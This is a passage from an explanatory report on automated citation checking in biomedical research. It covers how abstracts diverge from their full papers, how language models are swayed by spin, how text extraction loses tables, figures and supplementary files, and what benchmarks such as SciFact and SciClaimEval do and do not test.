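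To check a citation, a verifier has to find the specific detail the citing author chose, and find it in the cited paper. A good summary of the invented trial could omit the dosing schedule, but a verifier deciding whether doctors adjusted the dose every two weeks needs the one sentence in the methods section that describes it. Di Bernardo and Cheeseman make a similar distinction. They expected abstracts to be enough for a broad description of a gene, but note that methods, results and figures may be critical for a specific biological question.

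The cost of reading full texts also matters less when checking a single claim. At the prices they report, reading them for every human gene would cost very roughly $11,000 instead of $700, but a verifier checking the dosing claim has to read only one paper.

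## When the abstract disagrees with its own paper

A verifier can read an abstract correctly and still give the wrong verdict if the rest of the paper contradicts the abstract's statement about a claim or changes that statement's meaning. This error is harder to notice than a missing statement. If the abstract doesn't address the claim, a careful verifier returns "not enough information" (NEI), and someone can look further.

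### Four kinds of mismatch

The table shows four ways an abstract can disagree with its paper. The first row is the invented trial described earlier, and the others are variants of it. The primary outcome is the measure that researchers choose in advance to judge whether a treatment works. Spin is reporting that makes results look more favourable than the data warrant.

| Mismatch | What the abstract and the paper contain | Claim that the abstract wrongly supports |
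|---|---|---|
| Omission | The abstract gives the 8 mmHg fall but not the fact that it covers only the 290 people who completed treatment | Pressure fell by 8 mmHg among all randomised patients |
| Numerical discrepancy | The abstract has 8 mmHg and the results section has 6 mmHg | The drug lowered pressure by 8 mmHg |
| Changed primary outcome | The researchers planned to count strokes and found no difference, but the abstract presents blood pressure as the main result | The trial achieved its main goal |
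| Spin | Chance could easily explain the fall, but the abstract concludes that the drug is a promising treatment | The drug is effective |

These categories overlap. In *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026) use a classification that counts omitted and changed outcomes as spin, and they note that spin can be negligent as well as intentional. It still helps a verifier to separate the categories, because spin is sometimes visible in the abstract and the other three usually aren't.

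Most omissions only lead to NEI. An omission causes false support when the missing detail limits something the abstract states, as in the 8 mmHg claim. The abstract directly confirms the claim's drug, outcome and effect size. The only people it mentions are the 400 randomised adults, and readers normally assume a trial's result covers its participants unless the abstract says otherwise. The verifier therefore returns "supports" without misreading a sentence or inventing a fact, although the true figure for all 400 is 4 mmHg.

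Whoever wrote the false claim may have drawn the same inference from the abstract as the checker, and an abstract-only check is especially bad at catching that mistake.

### How often abstracts and articles disagree

*A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports* (Li, Abbade and colleagues, 2017), the best-known summary of the evidence, collected 17 biomedical studies. The level of inconsistency ranged from 4% to 78%, with a median of 39%. However, 11 of the studies compared conference abstracts with papers published later, rather than a paper's own abstract with its full text. Researchers often present a study before it is finished, so its numbers can change for innocent reasons. The 78%, for example, comes from cancer conference abstracts in which the number of patients analysed differed from the later paper. The median for major inconsistencies, 19%, comes entirely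 from conference studies.

The other six studies compared abstracts with their own articles, the comparison that matters for a verifier. In *Accuracy of data in abstracts of published research articles*, Pitkin, Branagan and Burmeister (1999) checked 44 articles from each of six general medical journals. They called an abstract deficient if it contained data that conflicted with the body or did not appear there. Between 18% and 68% of the abstracts were deficient, depending on the journal.

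Harris and colleagues (2002), whose study Li and colleagues include, applied a similar definition to 400 psychology articles and found 13% of the abstracts deficient. Ward, Kendrach and Price (2004), in *Accuracy of abstracts for original research articles in pharmacy journals*, found faults in 60.5% of 243 abstracts, counting formal faults such as text under the wrong heading. They found inaccurate information, or data that the article lacked, in 33.3% of the abstracts.

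None of these percentages measures how often an abstract falsely supports a claim. A number that appears only in the abstract may still be correct, and many discrepancies are too small to affect a verdict. An error in the abstract also matters only if the claim concerns the part that is wrong.

Newer evidence suggests that omissions are much more common than contradictions. Kamel and El-Sobky (2023), in *Reporting quality of abstracts and inconsistencies with full text articles*, examined 55 articles on treatments in children's orthopaedics. In 71%, the abstract left out patient eligibility criteria that the full text gave. Patient or disease figures in the abstract conflicted with those in the full text in only 11%. Of the 51 abstracts with a conclusion to assess, 9 (18%) claimed more than the results justified. The sample was small and not random, but the study is one of the few to count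 these problems separately.

Paraskevopoulou, Passali and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Less is More*, used automated scores to measure how well the bodies of 10,000 open-access biomedical articles supported their abstracts. One method, which uses a language model to look for errors sentence by sentence, scored 5,775 abstracts, with an average of 0.85 out of 1. The lowest tenth scored below 0.67. These scores are hard to interpret because the researchers had removed all tables and figures, so a correct number from a table could look unsupported. A second method gave scores almost unrelated to those from the first.

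### Spin and changed outcomes

Most research on spin concerns trials whose primary outcome was not statistically significant, meaning the data did not rule out chance as the explanation for any difference. *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron, Dutton and colleagues, 2010) examined 72 such trials and found spin in the results section of 38% of the abstracts and in the conclusions of 58%.

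These rates don't apply to trials in general. The 72 reports came from a set of 616 published reports, so the 42 abstracts with spun conclusions are about 7% of the 616. That is a minimum, since the researchers didn't assess the other reports for spin.

Later counts vary by field. Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, found spin in 57% of 93 abstracts, and *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* (2023) found it in 40 of 51 (78%). *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (2026) found it in 25 of 71 trials (35%). The most common form in the myeloma trials was optimistic language, such as calling a non-significant result "encouraging".

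Spin also occurs in studies of medical tests. Ochodo, de Haan and colleagues (2013), in *Overinterpretation and misreporting of diagnostic accuracy studies*, judged 23% of 126 abstracts overly optimistic. According to Li and colleagues, an abstract counted as overly optimistic if it gave only the best results or had stronger conclusions than the full paper.

There is less evidence outside medicine. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly authors stated their main result in different parts of a paper. The articles came from eight journals in fields from agronomy to the humanities. In six, the average rating was lowest for the discussion section. The other two, in the humanities and social sciences, had similar ratings throughout. The study covered only one publisher's journals, and the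 ratings measure how confident the wording is, so they don't show that the abstracts were wrong.

A changed primary outcome is hard to detect from an abstract because the reader has to know what the trial's researchers originally planned. In the dentistry study, the researchers identified the primary outcome of 46 of the 51 trials from the sample size calculation or the full text. Peacock, Peters and Peacock, in *How well do structured abstracts reflect the articles they summarize?*, found the correct primary outcome in 19 of 20 abstracts. Such changes may therefore be uncommon, but 20 trials are too few to be sure.

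A program can compare a trial's primary and reported outcomes fairly well once it has both. Ajdovec and colleagues asked small language models whether the two matched, and a vote among three models got 90% of 2,496 pairs right, with an F1 score of 0.78. The human annotator labelled one pair a mismatch because the primary outcome was blood pressure and the reported outcome was systolic pressure, which is narrower. But the researchers started with outcomes already extracted from the articles, and a verifier with only the abstract may not have both.

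### Whether reporting guidelines help

*CONSORT for Reporting Randomized Controlled Trials in Journal and Conference Abstracts* (Hopewell, Clarke and colleagues, 2008) is a guideline for abstracts of medical trials. It states that an abstract should accurately reflect the article and warns that omitting contrary results, such as side effects, could seriously mislead readers.

It isn't clear whether such rules make abstracts more consistent with their papers. Li and colleagues found little evidence on whether checklists help, and they cite a trial in which instructing authors to check their abstracts made no difference. Many journals require structured abstracts, with labelled sections for methods, results and conclusions. These are generally more informative than unstructured ones, but their conclusions can still contain spin.

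Encouragingly, spin may be becoming less common in psychiatry abstracts. Perlis (2025), in *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 Turbo to look for spin in 663 abstracts from three leading psychiatry journals. The model flagged 44.6% of them, but the odds of an abstract being flagged fell by about 8% a year between 2013 and 2023. The study doesn't show why, and Perlis cites another that found spin increasing in endometriosis trials.

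Strict editing may do more than guidelines to keep abstracts consistent with their papers. Cochrane describes a comparison of 66 systematic reviews about low back pain, in which 80% of the abstracts had spin and inconsistencies. The abstracts of Cochrane's own reviews agreed closely with their full texts, though there were only nine.

### How language models read spun abstracts

Spin can mislead language models even when the abstract contains enough information to detect it. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models on abstracts from 30 cancer trials with non-significant primary outcomes. Each abstract had two versions, the original with spin and one that earlier researchers had rewritten to remove it. The models rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients on a scale from 0 to 10.

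On average, the models rated the spun version 3.38 points higher. The gap for human experts was 0.71 in an earlier experiment with 300 clinicians, which The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* describes. Even models that were good at recognising spin gave inflated ratings. The models also carried the spin over into their plain-language summaries of the abstracts.

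Yun and colleagues then tried several instructions. They also repeated the experiment with 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, using GPT-4o to remove the spin. The table shows how much higher the models rated the spun versions.

| Instruction to the model | 30 cancer trials | 150 other abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the benefit | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| Rate it, given the model's own earlier verdict on whether the abstract has spin | 2.59 | 2.00 |
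| Rate it, given the correct answer on whether the abstract has spin | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| First decide whether the abstract has spin, then rate the benefit | 1.14 | Some improvement |

Asking the model to look for spin first takes little effort, and it removed about two-thirds of the gap for the cancer trials. It helped less with the other abstracts. Supplying the correct answer worked on both sets, but a verifier won't normally have it.

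A precise definition of spin may help models detect it. The 22 models averaged 67% accuracy at recognising spin in the cancer abstracts, while GPT-4 Turbo reached 95.8% on the same 60 abstracts when Perlis gave it a definition and a list of categories. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

These experiments measured ratings of benefit. Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to citation checking in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*. They asked three OpenAI models whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its primary outcome, first showing only the abstract's conclusions and later the whole abstract. The accuracy of the best model, o1, rose from 92% to 97%, and that of GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 87% to 90%.

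The model o1 classified ten unsuccessful trials as successful when given only the conclusions, but not when given the full abstract. In six of them, the conclusions didn't mention the primary outcome. Two were not really spin, because the conclusions correctly named the better treatment and o1 failed to identify that treatment as the control.

Adding more text from the abstract corrected these errors because that text contained the missing facts. The test provides less evidence about facts missing from the whole abstract, since Koechli and colleagues consulted the full paper only when the abstract was unclear about the primary outcome or its result.

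### Why a better model still needs more text

Even a reader who discounts an abstract's optimistic wording can't work out a trial's overall result from selected subgroups. One of the cancer abstracts that Yun and colleagues print is from a trial of whether adding a new method to a standard examination found more precancerous changes of the cervix. In the passage they reproduce, the spun version reports a higher detection rate among women with mildly abnormal test results. The rewritten version gives the result for the whole trial, where the difference was not significant. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit at 7 for the spun version and 3 for the rewritten one. Some of that gap may be due to wording, but the two passages also contain different results.

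Suppose two trials have identical abstracts reporting an 8 mmHg fall, but the figure covers all 400 randomised patients in the first trial and only the 290 who completed treatment in the second. A claim that the figure covers all randomised patients is then true of the first trial and false of the second. An abstract-only verifier receives the same text for both, so it has no basis for giving them different verdicts, however capable its model is.

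If one in five such abstracts omitted that the result covered only participants who completed the study, a verifier that always answered "supports" would be wrong 20% of the time. One that always answered "not enough information" would avoid those errors but fail to confirm the 80% of claims that are sound.

A better model might still notice that the abstract never gives the number of patients analysed, and return NEI. But that omission is common. In some of the studies that Li and colleagues collected, mostly of conference abstracts, 44–59% of abstracts gave too little information about the numbers enrolled and analysed. The model also can't correctly conclude "contradicts" without the 4 mmHg figure, unless it remembers the paper from its training, which amounts to having read more text.

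The verifier also has to read the right part of the paper. Boutron and colleagues found spin in the main-text conclusions of 50% of the trials they examined, but in the main-text results of only 29%. A program that searches the full text for a sentence resembling the claim may find one in the conclusions, with the same spin as the abstract. To reject the 8 mmHg claim, it has to find the result for all 400 patients.

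## Evidence found only in tables, figures and supplementary files

In the invented trial, the result for all 400 patients is in the prose, but the number of patients with dizziness is only in a table, and the results for people over 70 are only in a supplementary file.

A person checking a claim would look at the tables and download the supplementary files, but a program often works from text that other software has extracted from a PDF or web page. That software may drop the figures, scramble the tables and skip the supplementary files.

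### What text extraction loses

The trial's table of side effects might list dizziness as 24 (12%) in the drug column and 12 (6%) in the placebo column. A PDF mainly records where each piece of text goes on the page, and often nothing in the file connects a number to its column. Simple extraction software turns the row into "Dizziness 24 (12%) 12 (6%)" and may put the column headings several lines away. The verifier then has the right numbers but not the group each belongs to. If it swaps the groups, dizziness looks half as common on the drug as on the placebo, and it returns "contradicts" for a sound citation. The digit filter that Westergaard and colleagues applied to their PDFs would delete the row.

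More careful conversion also produces errors. Ho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SciClaimEval*, used GPT-5-nano, a small language model, to convert tables from papers into a structured format. They started from LaTeX and HTML, which should have been easier to convert than PDFs because they mark each cell. When the researchers checked 100 converted tables by hand, they found that 19 had major errors, meaning that the content didn't match the original. Another 22 had errors they considered minor, such as a missing top row. For the dizziness claim, even a missing top row could be serious, because it might hold the names of the two groups. Images of the tables were much more reliable, with only one of 100 rendered incorrectly and three with faulty captions.

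Extraction can damage ordinary text too. In *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (Sharma, 2026), an expert looked for calculation settings in the PDFs of physics papers. Converting the PDFs to text had destroyed six (6.7%) of the settings the expert found.

Figures usually disappear, leaving only their captions. *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases* (Rao, Jalalypour and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects laboratory measurements of drugs that make cells destroy particular proteins. The system removes all images before a language model reads each paper. The researchers compared its output with databases that people had compiled from the same papers. For one family of these drugs, molecular glues, the system missed 70 of the database's 136 records, and 93% of those 70 relied on figures. So nearly half of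 the human curators' records depended on graphs and other images that the system had removed.

For another family, PROTACs, figures accounted for 65% of the missed records, but the researchers reviewed only 20.

The same system has an F1 score of 0.98 for molecular glues despite missing half of a database, because the experts who wrote the answer key had instructions to ignore images too, including tables that publishers had embedded as pictures. The score measures how well the system reads text and real tables, and doesn't penalize it for missing evidence in figures.

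### Supplementary files that nobody opens

The evidence needed to check the claim about people over 70 is in a separate file from the article, so the software can extract the article perfectly and still miss that evidence. The article itself might contain only a pointer, such as "results by age are in Supplementary Table 4".

Genetics has the best measurements of how much this matters, because curators of its databases record each genetic variant (a difference from the reference DNA sequence) with the paper that reported it. In *Literature mining of genetic variants for curation*, Jimeno Yepes and Verspoor (2014) ran a text-mining program on such papers to see how many of the recorded variants it would find. They used 563 open-access articles that supplied 33,814 entries in COSMIC, a database of mutations in cancers, and 13 articles that supplied 252 entries in InSiGHT, which covers hereditary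 tumours of the digestive tract.

| What the program searched | COSMIC variants found | InSiGHT variants found |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Full text | 2.1% | 7.9% |
| Full text and tables | 2.7% | 14.7% |
| Supplementary files alone | 50.6% | 34.9% |
| All of these | 52.9% | 45.6% |

The program found fewer than 3% of the COSMIC variants in the full text and its tables. Adding the supplementary files raised this to more than half.

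Most of the rest were also in the papers' files, but in forms the program couldn't recognise. Some spreadsheets split the details of one variant across several columns. Some tables had "Del exon 3" where the database used the standard notation, and one had a footnote letter in the middle of a variant's name.

These are percentages of variants, so a few papers with very long lists dominate them. In COSMIC as a whole, 4% of the articles account for about 80% of the variants. Among papers with at most ten recorded variants, the program found 42% of the variants in the full text, compared with 0.4% among papers with more than 30. Both figures exclude papers in which it found no variants at all. The InSiGHT result is even more fragile, because everything in that row of the table comes from the only one of the 13 articles that had supplementary files.

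A claim about a variant is therefore much easier to check than the table suggests if the paper reports only three. Checking a claim about one of the thousands of variants in a large cancer study almost certainly requires the supplementary files. Clinical trials probably differ from both, because their supplementary files tend to contain protocols, extra outcomes and subgroup results rather than long lists. The genetics figures show how large the gap can be, but they shouldn't be applied to medicine in general.

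In *Assessing the use of supplementary materials to improve genomic variant discovery*, Pasche, Mottaz and colleagues (2023) used a search engine for the biomedical literature to look up 1,803 variants, first in abstracts and full texts and then in 4.2 million supplementary files. Adding the supplementary files raised the average number of documents found per variant from 4.4 to 10.1. For 907 variants, they found nothing in the abstracts and full texts, but they found at least one document for 571 of these (63%) in the supplementary files.

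The researchers checked 41 of these documents, covering six variants, and found that about two-thirds were relevant. Many supplementary files list hundreds of variants from different genes, so a program can easily match the right variant name to the wrong gene. Text recognition in images caused further errors, such as reading an L as a pound sign. A citation checker could also match a claim to the wrong result. If the trial's supplementary file reports six outcomes for each of ten subgroups, only one of those 60 results is for systolic pressure in people over 70.

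The correct documents contained mostly minor results, such as a computer's prediction of whether a variant is harmful, or the variant's frequency in a population. The articles didn't discuss these results individually. An author could still cite one of them, and a verifier with only the article wouldn't find it there.

Opening the files is no longer very difficult or expensive. Rao and colleagues' system handles PDF, Word, Excel and plain-text files and unpacks ZIP archives. In spreadsheets, it merges headings that span several rows into one per column. The language model first extracts records from the article, then searches the supplementary files one at a time for any it missed. One run over 211 papers cost about $37, or less than 20 cents a paper.

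The system still misses records in dense tables. In the 15 PROTAC papers that experts had annotated, it missed 29 records, 21 of them for five compounds in a single supplementary spreadsheet. It had extracted other compounds in the same format from that spreadsheet, so it had opened the file but read only part of it. A verifier that did this with the trial's subgroup results might report that the file contains nothing about people over 70. The annotators noted whether each record came from the article or a supplementary file, but the researchers used these notes only for quality control. The results don't separate the two sources, so they don't show how many records the supplementary files added.

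### When an unopened file counts as an omission

Sharma's audit shows how unread files can distort a conclusion about a whole field. The audit checked whether papers on a class of two-dimensional materials report every setting needed to repeat their calculations. A small language model searched 57 papers, and only 19 (33%) seemed to report everything. But the program never downloaded supplementary files, so it recorded settings reported only there as missing.

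Reporting was complete in 10 of the 17 preprints (59%) but in only 9 of the 40 journal versions (22%). Sharma attributes the difference to journals' length limits, which push technical details into supplementary files. This is plausible, since authors seem unlikely to be so much more careful in their preprints, but nobody opened the files to check.

The program also overlooked settings that were in the text. It found 67% of those that an expert found, and when it marked a setting as missing, it was right only 36.5% of the time. Better hardware raised that figure to at most 47%. For 5 of 25 papers, the program and the expert disagreed on whether reporting was complete, but the disagreements went in both directions and left a net difference of one paper. So misreading probably didn't change the 33% very much. But the expert didn't have the supplementary files either, so this comparison can't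 correct for what they contain.

A citation checker can avoid the same mistake by returning "not enough information" (NEI) when it finds nothing about people over 70, and listing the file it didn't open. This adds one line of output and lets a person finish the check in a minute or two.

### How well models read tables and figures

A verifier that receives a table or figure intact still has to interpret it correctly. Text-only benchmarks can't test this, and neither can the Citation-Integrity corpus, a collection of biomedical citations that leaves out evidence in tables and figures. Several newer benchmarks do test it, but their claims come from or concern the paper containing the table or figure, not a later paper that cites it.

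The largest of them, *SCIVER* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), contains 3,000 claims about 1,113 computer-science papers. Eighteen graduate students wrote claims that each need at least one chart or table to verify, then introduced factual errors into about half of them. Models receive charts, images of tables and several hundred words of surrounding text. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o4-mini, judged 77.7% of the test claims correctly. Two experts averaged 93.8%, though on only 40 claims.

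o4-mini did worse on claims that required more reasoning. It got 85.0% right when it had to find and interpret a single piece of information, and 67.6% when it also needed knowledge of the field. The dizziness claim is the easier kind, since checking it only requires finding two numbers in one row and comparing them.

In *MUSCICLAIMS*, Lal, Kashi and colleagues (2025) used figures from physics, chemistry and biology journals. These figures often combine several graphs and microscope images. The researchers took 505 sentences, each supported by a figure, and edited each one to contradict its figure, for example by changing "high" to "low". They also paired each original sentence with an unrelated figure from the same paper, for which the right answer is "neutral". This gave 1,515 claim-figure pairs. The "neutral" pairs resemble cases where a verifier opens the right paper but looks at the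 wrong figure.

The best models at the time, o3 and o4-mini, had an F1 score of 0.72. Most of the models leaned towards answering "supported". GPT-4o, for example, recognised 86% of the supported claims but only 25% of the contradicted ones, even when it explained its reasoning first. For o4-mini, the figures were 84% and 57%. A citation checker with this tendency would wrongly report that some sources support the claims citing them.

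Both benchmarks create false claims by editing true ones, and the editing can leave clues in the wording. If false claims contain "not" unusually often, a model can do well without looking at the evidence. Ho and colleagues avoided this in their dataset, SciClaimEval, by altering the evidence instead. Most claims appear twice with the same wording, once with the original table or figure and once with a version that no longer supports them, so a model can't use the wording to tell the two cases apart. Annotators changed numbers in cells, swapped the names of rows or columns, or exchanged labels in a graph's legend. For the dizziness claim, they could have swapped "drug" and "placebo" at the top of the table.

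The dataset has 1,664 samples from 180 papers in machine learning, natural language processing and medicine. On the test samples, o4-mini had a macro-F1 of 81.7 for tables and 75.4 for figures. People scored 87.9 for tables and 89.6 for figures on a set of 80 samples. The gap between the model and people was therefore much wider for figures.

### Judging one version of the evidence or comparing two

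A later competition with 14 teams used a slightly cleaned version of this dataset, with 1,633 samples. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. NTCIR is a series of evaluations in which research teams run their systems on the same data.

In the main task, a system had to decide whether a given table or figure supported a claim. The ranking used pair accuracy, which gave a system credit for a claim only if it answered "supported" for the original table or figure and "refuted" for the altered version. Random guessing would give 25%.

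Two teams reached 98.1%, but the test data contained both versions of the evidence for most claims, and the rules didn't forbid systems from comparing them. All six top-ranked systems did so. The best system that judged each version on its own, from a team called TakasuLab, reached 73.8%.

Comparing the two versions of a table makes the task easier in two ways. First, the difference between them shows which row matters. For example, one table might list 24 cases of dizziness on the drug and 12 on the placebo, while the other reverses these numbers. Second, only one of the tables supports the claim, so the system just has to decide which fits better and give the other the opposite label. The organisers' baseline picked the right version 81.9% of the time when given both, but its pair accuracy in the main task was only 61.1%.

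A citation checker has only one claim and one published paper, with no altered copy to reveal the decisive number. It also can't assume that one of two answers must be "refuted", because the citation may well be sound. Ho and colleagues make the same point about reviewers and authors, and call access to pairs a shortcoming of their design. The 73.8% is therefore a much better guide to citation checking than the 98.1%.

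The 24.3-point gap somewhat exaggerates the difference, however, because it compares teams whose systems also differed in other ways. The two leading teams also tried their own systems without the pairs, on the development data that teams used for practice. One fell from 95.7% to 74.4%, a loss of 21 points, and the other fell from 94.3% to 82.7%, a loss of 12 points.

The scoring also widens the gap, because a system gets credit only when it labels both versions of a claim correctly. TakasuLab's system labelled 86.5% of the individual samples correctly. At that accuracy, it would get both versions right only about 75% of the time if its errors were independent, which is close to its actual score. Systems that compare the versions tend to get both right or both wrong, so they lose almost nothing under this rule. The gap between TakasuLab and the winner is 11.5 points when measured by individual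 samples.

Accuracy on individual samples is the more natural measure for citation checking, and 86.5% means about one wrong verdict in seven. TakasuLab's macro-F1 was also 86.5, close to the scores of the people who judged the 80 samples. A verifier with this accuracy would still raise many false alarms. If 17 of 100 citations were wrong, which is the average rate in medicine, it would correctly flag about 15 of them and wrongly flag about 11 of the 83 sound ones.

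Newer models have helped less than one might expect. SciTrue, one of the leading teams, tested recent models on the development data without pairs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a pair accuracy of 74.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 70.2%, while the much older o4-mini had reached 68.2% on an earlier version of nearly the same data. The design of the system around the model may matter at least as much as the model. For example, TakasuLab's system wrote short programs to check the conditions in a claim, which is a sensible way to test whether one number is twice another.

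Two other results are more encouraging. Only a few of the competing systems tended to answer "supported", so the bias that Lal and colleagues found may be fading. Systems also did about as well with images of tables as with structured versions such as LaTeX. This is weak evidence because few teams submitted runs with structured tables. But if the result holds, a verifier could give the model a picture of the page and avoid many text extraction errors.

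None of these benchmarks tests whether a verifier can obtain the evidence. Wang and colleagues supply the relevant excerpts from the paper, and the other two datasets supply a single table or figure. Lal and colleagues discarded sentences that refer to supplementary figures, and SciClaimEval excludes appendices. A verifier checking the dizziness claim would first have to get past any paywall and find the right table among several. For the claim about people over 70, it would also have to find and open a supplementary file. Ho and colleagues plan to add cited papers as evidence in a future edition.

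## What abstract-level benchmarks test and leave untested

Many of the scores developers report for verifiers come from benchmarks that supply only abstracts, and the annotators also judged the claims from abstracts. A high score therefore shows that a verifier agrees with the annotators about the abstract, but not how often it would be right about the full paper.

### How SciFact works

Several of these benchmarks build on SciFact, a set of 1,409 biomedical claims and 5,183 abstracts that Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Fact or Fiction*. The researchers chose papers with at least ten citations, mostly from well-known journals such as *Nature* and *JAMA*, and collected sentences that cite them. Annotators skipped sentences that didn't state a specific finding and turned each of the others into up to three short claims, each about a single finding. For example, one sentence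 was about the need to study a signalling pathway in fat tissue, but it included the claim that IL-6, an immune-system protein, plays a major role in heart disease. The annotator kept only the part about IL-6. Annotators wrote the claims without seeing the cited abstracts.

Citing authors usually describe their sources correctly, so this process yields few false claims. An expert therefore wrote false ones by negating existing claims, mostly reversing the direction of an effect. For example, "A high microerythrocyte count protects against severe anemia" became a claim that a high count makes severe anaemia more likely. The expert avoided obvious words such as "not", which could reveal that a claim was false. This seems to have worked fairly well, since a model that saw only the claims was right 44.5% of the time, little better than always answering "supports".

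Other annotators compared each claim with the cited abstract and recorded whether the abstract supported the claim, refuted it, or contained nothing to settle it. Most later benchmarks call this last label NEI (not enough information). The annotators found evidence in 63% of the cited abstracts and marked the sentences that contained it. On 232 pairs labelled twice, agreement was 0.75.

In the full test, a system receives a claim and all 5,183 abstracts. It has to find the abstracts with evidence, decide whether each supports or refutes the claim, and pick out up to three sentences as justification. The score is an F1 for finding and labelling the abstracts with evidence, so a system gets no credit for recognising that an abstract contains no evidence. It does lose points if it presents such an abstract as evidence.

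The first system, from Wadden and colleagues, scored 46.5 out of 100. In 2021, 11 teams competed on the same data, and the best reached 67.2, as Wadden and Lo (2021) report in *Overview and Insights from the SCIVER Shared Task on Scientific Claim Verification*. (The 2025 benchmark of charts and tables described earlier has the same name but is unrelated.)

### The reasons for using abstracts

Wadden and colleagues say they didn't use full papers because abstracts are easier to annotate in large numbers, more than 60% of abstracts contained the evidence, and annotators in earlier full-document projects had agreed poorly. In one of those projects, which covered 314 citations of 20 papers, agreement was 21.7%.

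The first reason is hard to dispute, but the second also means that 37% of the cited abstracts had no evidence for or against the claim. The share is probably higher for ordinary citations, because SciFact's annotators dropped sentences without a specific finding and simplified the rest.

The third reason isn't conclusive either, because the length of the papers may not have been the main problem. Annotators in the earlier project worked with whole citation sentences, which Wadden and colleagues themselves consider harder to verify than short claims. In a later study by He and colleagues, annotators reached an agreement of 0.75 using categories that require the full paper.

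Most papers whose abstracts don't address the cited claim probably do contain the evidence for it. About 17% of quotations in medicine are wrong. Abstracts don't address the claim in 37% of citations, so even if all the errors fell in that group, the remaining 20 percentage points, more than half of the group, would be sound citations with their evidence elsewhere in the paper. This estimate is rough because the error rate comes from a different set of papers.

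### What SciFact-Open changed

*SciFact-Open* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2022) kept 279 of the claims but expanded the collection to 500,000 abstracts. That makes about 140 million claim-abstract pairs, far too many for people to read, so annotators checked only the 250 pairs that each of four systems ranked as most likely to contain evidence. This left 732 pairs after duplicates were removed, and the annotators found evidence in 251 of them.

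Every pair that nobody checked counts as NEI (not enough information). Some of these labels must be wrong, because the procedure that selected pairs for the annotators would have picked only 82% of 209 pairs already known to contain evidence.

F1 scores fell by roughly 15 to 30 points on the larger collection. This drop matters for a search engine, but much less for checking citations, where the paper to read is already identified.

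SciFact-Open reports that in 44% of 206 claim-abstract pairs with evidence, the abstract was broader or narrower than the claim, or about something merely related. For example, most of the evidence refuted the claim that drinking alcohol reduces the risk of cancer, but one abstract suggested a lower risk of thyroid cancer and was labelled as supporting the claim. In a citation check, the claim would overstate that abstract's finding. Mocan and colleagues' tool has a separate verdict for such cases, "partially supported", but SciFact-Open does not.

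### SCitance and its artificial contradictions

SCitance is closer to real citation checking because it uses citation sentences as their authors wrote them. *Zero-shot Scientific Claim Verification Using LLMs and Citation Text* (Alvarez, Bennett and Wang, 2024) describes the dataset, whose sentences come from SciFact's source material. Of SCitance's 656 entries, 251 are supported, 225 contradicted and 180 NEI.

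The 225 contradicted entries are synthetic citations that GPT-3.5 produced by negating real sentences with as few changes as possible. For example, one sentence stated that 90% of sudden infant deaths occur before six months of age, and GPT-3.5 changed the figure to 10%. The researchers discarded versions whose length had changed by more than a tenth, and had GPT-4 check that the rest were proper negations.

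The labels came from SciFact, whose annotators judged short claims rather than whole sentences. Suppose a sentence makes a claim about IL-6 and also mentions a pathway in fat tissue. An abstract could support the claim without mentioning the pathway, and this method would still count the whole sentence as supported, though a careful verifier might reasonably disagree with that label.

The contradictions may also be too easy to spot. Given the sentences without the abstracts, GPT-4 still distinguished supported from contradicted ones about 70% of the time, compared with 53% for always choosing the more common answer. Alvarez and colleagues consider the 70% low enough to rule out a significant bias, but it seems high for a model given no evidence. GPT-4 may have relied on facts from its training or on odd wording. Mocan and colleagues also think that explicit signs of negation inflate scores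 on SCitance.

### Health benchmarks and the two meanings of NEI

The health benchmarks listed in *Scientific Fact-Checking* (Vladika and Matthes, 2023) differ in how much text they supply. HealthVer has 1,855 claims based on popular web searches, and *MultiVerS* (2021) describes how the dataset pairs them with abstracts. COVID-Fact and CoVERT mix research with news, while PubHealth uses articles from fact-checking websites instead of research papers.

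Some tests give models less than a full abstract. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs for Scientific Claim Verification*, combined SciFact with CliniFact, a set of claims about clinical research. Their models read only the five sentences from each source that best matched the claim. The best model, Qwen3 8B, had a macro-F1 of 0.79. But the researchers removed the SciFact claims that had no evidence, so every "not enough information" (NEI) claim came from CliniFact and every contradicted claim came from SciFact. The score therefore doesn't show whether, for claims of the same kind, a model can tell an abstract that doesn't address the claim from one that contradicts it.

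Similar tests exist outside medicine. *Can Large Language Models Discern Evidence for Scientific Hypotheses?* (2023) tests whether models can find evidence in abstracts for or against social science hypotheses.

Vladika and Matthes point out that NEI (not enough information) doesn't mean the same thing in all of these benchmarks. In SciFact, it means the abstract contains no suitable evidence. In some other datasets, it means the evidence is relevant but inconclusive. PubMedFact1k, which Vinod and Erk (2026) present in *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking*, uses the second meaning. It turns 1,000 yes/no/maybe questions about medical abstracts into claims, and "maybe" becomes NEI.

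| Benchmark | Text supplied | What NEI means |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact | Abstracts | The abstract has no evidence about the claim |
| SciFact-Open | Abstracts | The abstract has no evidence, or nobody checked it |
| SCitance | The cited abstract | The abstract has no evidence about the short claim in SciFact |
| HealthVer | Abstracts | The abstract has too little information for a verdict |
| PubMedFact1k | One abstract | The answer to the original question was "maybe" |

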